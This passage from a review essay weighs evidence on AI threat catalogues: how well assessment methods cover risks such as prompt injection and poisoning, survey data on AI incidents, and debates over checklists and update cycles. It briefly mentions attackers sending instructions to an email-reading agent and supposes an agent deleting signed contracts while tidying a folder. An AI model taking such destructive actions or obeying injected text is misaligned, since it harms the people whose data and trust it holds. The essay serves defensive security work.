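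Two of the three methods found four of the nine: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning and excessive use of computing power. The third found only the last three. None covered the supply chain, unsafe handling of outputs, excessive agency, leaked system instructions or misinformation. These are serious gaps, although the researchers counted only clear matches, so the true coverage may be slightly better.

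Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the findings. They considered prompt injection, poisoning and disclosure the most valuable threats, and one said that the team on its own would not have noticed the risk of leaks through cloud services. This is modest but direct evidence that a team can learn something new from a list of AI threats. However, the developers didn't apply the methods themselves, and nobody recorded what they would have found without any method.

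Language models can also draft threat lists, but there is little evidence on how complete the drafts are. *Beyond the Mandate* compares its catalogue of threats to AI payment agents with a list from STRIDE-GPT, a tool that lists threats based on a system description, and uses a language model to judge how far the two match. The researchers acknowledge that basing both lists on the same description may have increased the agreement, and the comparison can't reveal a threat that both lists omit.

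Other studies cover narrower tasks. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tests how well eight models, in 52 configurations, sort threats into the six STRIDE categories. Models with extra training in telecommunications or cybersecurity did not consistently beat general-purpose ones. The result is only weak evidence of how stronger models would perform, or of how well any model finds threats. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, planned a controlled experiment on whether advice from a language model helps people check threats that someone has already identified. They ran a pilot with 41 students to improve the design.

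A study of actual incidents would need far more participants. If 2 per cent of organisations suffered a successful attack on an AI system each year and new catalogue entries halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 organisations with the entries and 2,300 without. Those numbers would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They would also have to allow for better detection, because a team that has just learned the signs of data poisoning may report more attacks than before, even if fewer succeed.

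### How organisations treat AI threats

Most recent surveys come from companies that sell security or compliance products, and they show what people worry about more clearly than what has happened to them. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) covers more than 1,500 security professionals. In Darktrace's *The Attack Surface*, 61 per cent of respondents named exposure of sensitive data as a main concern about AI, 49 per cent named software vulnerabilities in AI tools, 34 per cent named poisoning and other threats to the model itself, and 23 per cent named the AI supply chain.

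Estimates of how many organisations have met such threats vary widely:

- A survey by Sprinto found that nearly one in three organisations had a major AI-related security incident in the past year, according to Business Today (2026).
- In an IBM study, 13 per cent of 600 organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application. Aona points out that all 600 had already suffered a data breach of some kind between March 2024 and February 2025.

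These figures may be compatible, because "AI-related incident" can cover much more than an attack on a model. IBM's percentage would also be far lower across all organisations. If one in five had suffered a breach in that period, 13 per cent of those would be 2.6 per cent of the total. Neither figure gives the likelihood of a particular attack, such as poisoned training data.

TechInformed reports on a Check Point survey in which only 17 per cent of organisations had widely introduced controls such as input checks and limits on which tools an AI application may use. In the same survey, 56 per cent either had no formal process for testing the security of generative AI applications or tested them only occasionally.

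Small academic studies help explain this. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals. Those with a security background were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, but a machine learning background had no significant link with concern. The sample is too small to settle the question, but the finding is a reason to invite security staff to a brainstorm about AI, not only the data scientists who built the system. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), based on 15 interviews, three participants thought existing security measures served at least part of their AI. One complained that the ISO standard they used did not address AI-specific threats.

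Earlier studies found similar gaps. According to Kakkad and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations in 2020 and concluded that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites a study by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24 per cent had not heard of any of the common attacks the study listed.

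Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and found that evasion and poisoning occur in practice. ENISA's 2023 framework quotes the survey's figures. Those figures and IBM's 13 per cent can't be used to show a trend, because the survey covered individual practitioners and IBM studied organisations that had already suffered a breach.

### Do lists encourage box-ticking?

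Critics worry that assessors with a list will tick off its entries and overlook other threats. Some evidence supports this. One participant in the air traffic experiment, who had no catalogue, watched colleagues get lost in the BSI volume and keep returning to "the same two or three items". The three AI methods in the German study also had the same gaps, so using all three would still have missed excessive agency.

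*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that security threat modelling protects a system from its surroundings, whereas many harms from AI come from the system itself. It therefore recommends safety methods, which can treat an attack as one hazard among others. A catalogue that lists only attackers would miss, for example, an AI agent that deletes signed contracts while tidying a folder.

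The best reply is that a team can brainstorm before it consults a catalogue, so that the list doesn't limit its first ideas. In group interviews with 20 air traffic experts, Labunets and colleagues heard that a catalogue is more useful after a brainstorm, to check for anything the group has forgotten. BSI's procedure starts with the list and then looks for additional threats, but a team could easily reverse the order. This seems sensible, though no experiment has compared the two orders.

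For *Check, Check, Check, We Got Those* (2023), Bergström, Lundgren and colleagues interviewed 19 air traffic professionals and found that catalogues had benefits such as consistency, a starting point and new viewpoints. They also concluded that users, especially novices, need to understand a catalogue's purpose and limits.

On balance, the evidence favours having a threat catalogue. The experts who had one did better, and nobody has shown that people find more threats without one. But box-ticking is a real problem with long catalogues and inexperienced users. A team can reduce it by keeping the catalogue short, including accidents, and telling assessors that it is incomplete.

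### Do laboratory attacks crowd out likelier ones?

Security teams that spend time on model inversion have less time to deal with stolen passwords. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* reports that research on attacks often uses settings that don't match real applications. Most of this research also concerns evasion, while practitioners worry more about poisoning and model theft. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse and colleagues, 2023) adds that practitioners' low concern may be justified, because companies give outsiders little access to their models. IBM's figures also support giving priority to ordinary security, since 87 per cent of the organisations with a breach did not report one involving an AI model or application.

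But access has changed since 2023. An agent that reads incoming email lets anyone who emails it send text to its model. Ordinary and AI-specific attacks can also form a single chain, as they probably did at Cline. An assessor who considered only stolen credentials would have checked how Cline stored its tokens, but might not have asked who could give its agent instructions.

AI threats also do not seem to be taking over security budgets. In a survey by the AI security company HiddenLayer, more than 40 per cent of organisations spent less than a tenth of their budget on AI security, according to Business Journal Daily. Darktrace's respondents were more concerned about exposed data and ordinary software flaws than about attacks on models. These findings do not prove that organisations divide their effort well, but they suggest that the crowding out of other security work is a future risk rather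 than a present one.

The objection supports leaving attacks out of an assessment when their preconditions are absent. If a model runs inside a factory and no outsider can query it or see its outputs, the assessor can mark model extraction through queries as "not relevant" in a minute. The objection doesn't justify leaving the entry out of the catalogue, because the same company may open a public chatbot next year.

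### Do overlapping taxonomies cost more than they return?

Every link from an entry to an outside taxonomy takes time to check, and specialists often disagree about the right match. The German study partly supports the critics. One of its three methods, ThreatFinderAI, draws on MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's AI Exchange, a separate OWASP guide to AI security, but it covered only the same four OWASP risks as a simpler method without tool support. It did link disclosure to more parts of the system.

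Supporters can reply that a shared vocabulary saves time. The air traffic experts considered clear terminology essential for exchanging results, and one said an excellent method is pointless if people can't share what it produces. This mainly supports using one set of names consistently, and it doesn't show that four sets of links are better than one.

The seven developers rated ThreatFinderAI, a software tool, best on every question, including how much effort it would take to use regularly. They hadn't used it themselves, so their ratings are first impressions. To adopt such methods, they said they would want templates, short training sessions, clear ownership and a connection to their work-tracking system, none of which requires another taxonomy.

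The critics have the better case, at least for links that a team maintains by hand. No study has measured how much work a crosswalk saves, but the work of updating one is obvious to anyone who has to do it. A link is worth keeping if somebody uses it, for example to find controls, watch for new vulnerabilities or show an auditor that an entry covers a legal requirement. The team can delete the rest.

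### Do entries age faster than reviews can update them?

Lists of AI threats and controls go out of date quickly. In December 2025, Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* reported that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, proposed four additions to its own list of controls for AI. One was a defence against prompt injection, an attack researchers had described three years earlier. The German study used OWASP's 2025 list as its benchmark, and OWASP replaced that edition within months.

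Some parts of a catalogue entry go out of date faster than others. Researchers showed how to poison spam filters in 2008, and a description of that attack would still be correct today. But the affected products, the success rate, the cost of an attack and the controls that work all change, so they belong in separate, dated fields that a reviewer can update without rewriting the description.

An annual review is too slow for systems that change every month. Cline launched its bug-report agent in December, and altered software was released less than two months later, in February. A yearly review held in November would have come before the agent existed, and the next would have come about nine months after the release. A rule requiring a review of every new agent or permission would have applied on the day the agent launched, although somebody would still have had to notice the danger.

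Automation might help with the routine part of this work. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) proposes using a language model to draft threat models and update them as an application develops. Such a system could flag entries affected by a change, but a person should confirm each edit until tests show how many threats the system misses.

The objection is therefore decisive against a fixed annual cycle, but not against a catalogue whose owners review entries when something changes. Such reviews depend on someone being responsible for them, and many organisations may struggle to appoint that person. In HiddenLayer's survey, 73 per cent reported internal conflict over who is responsible for AI security controls.
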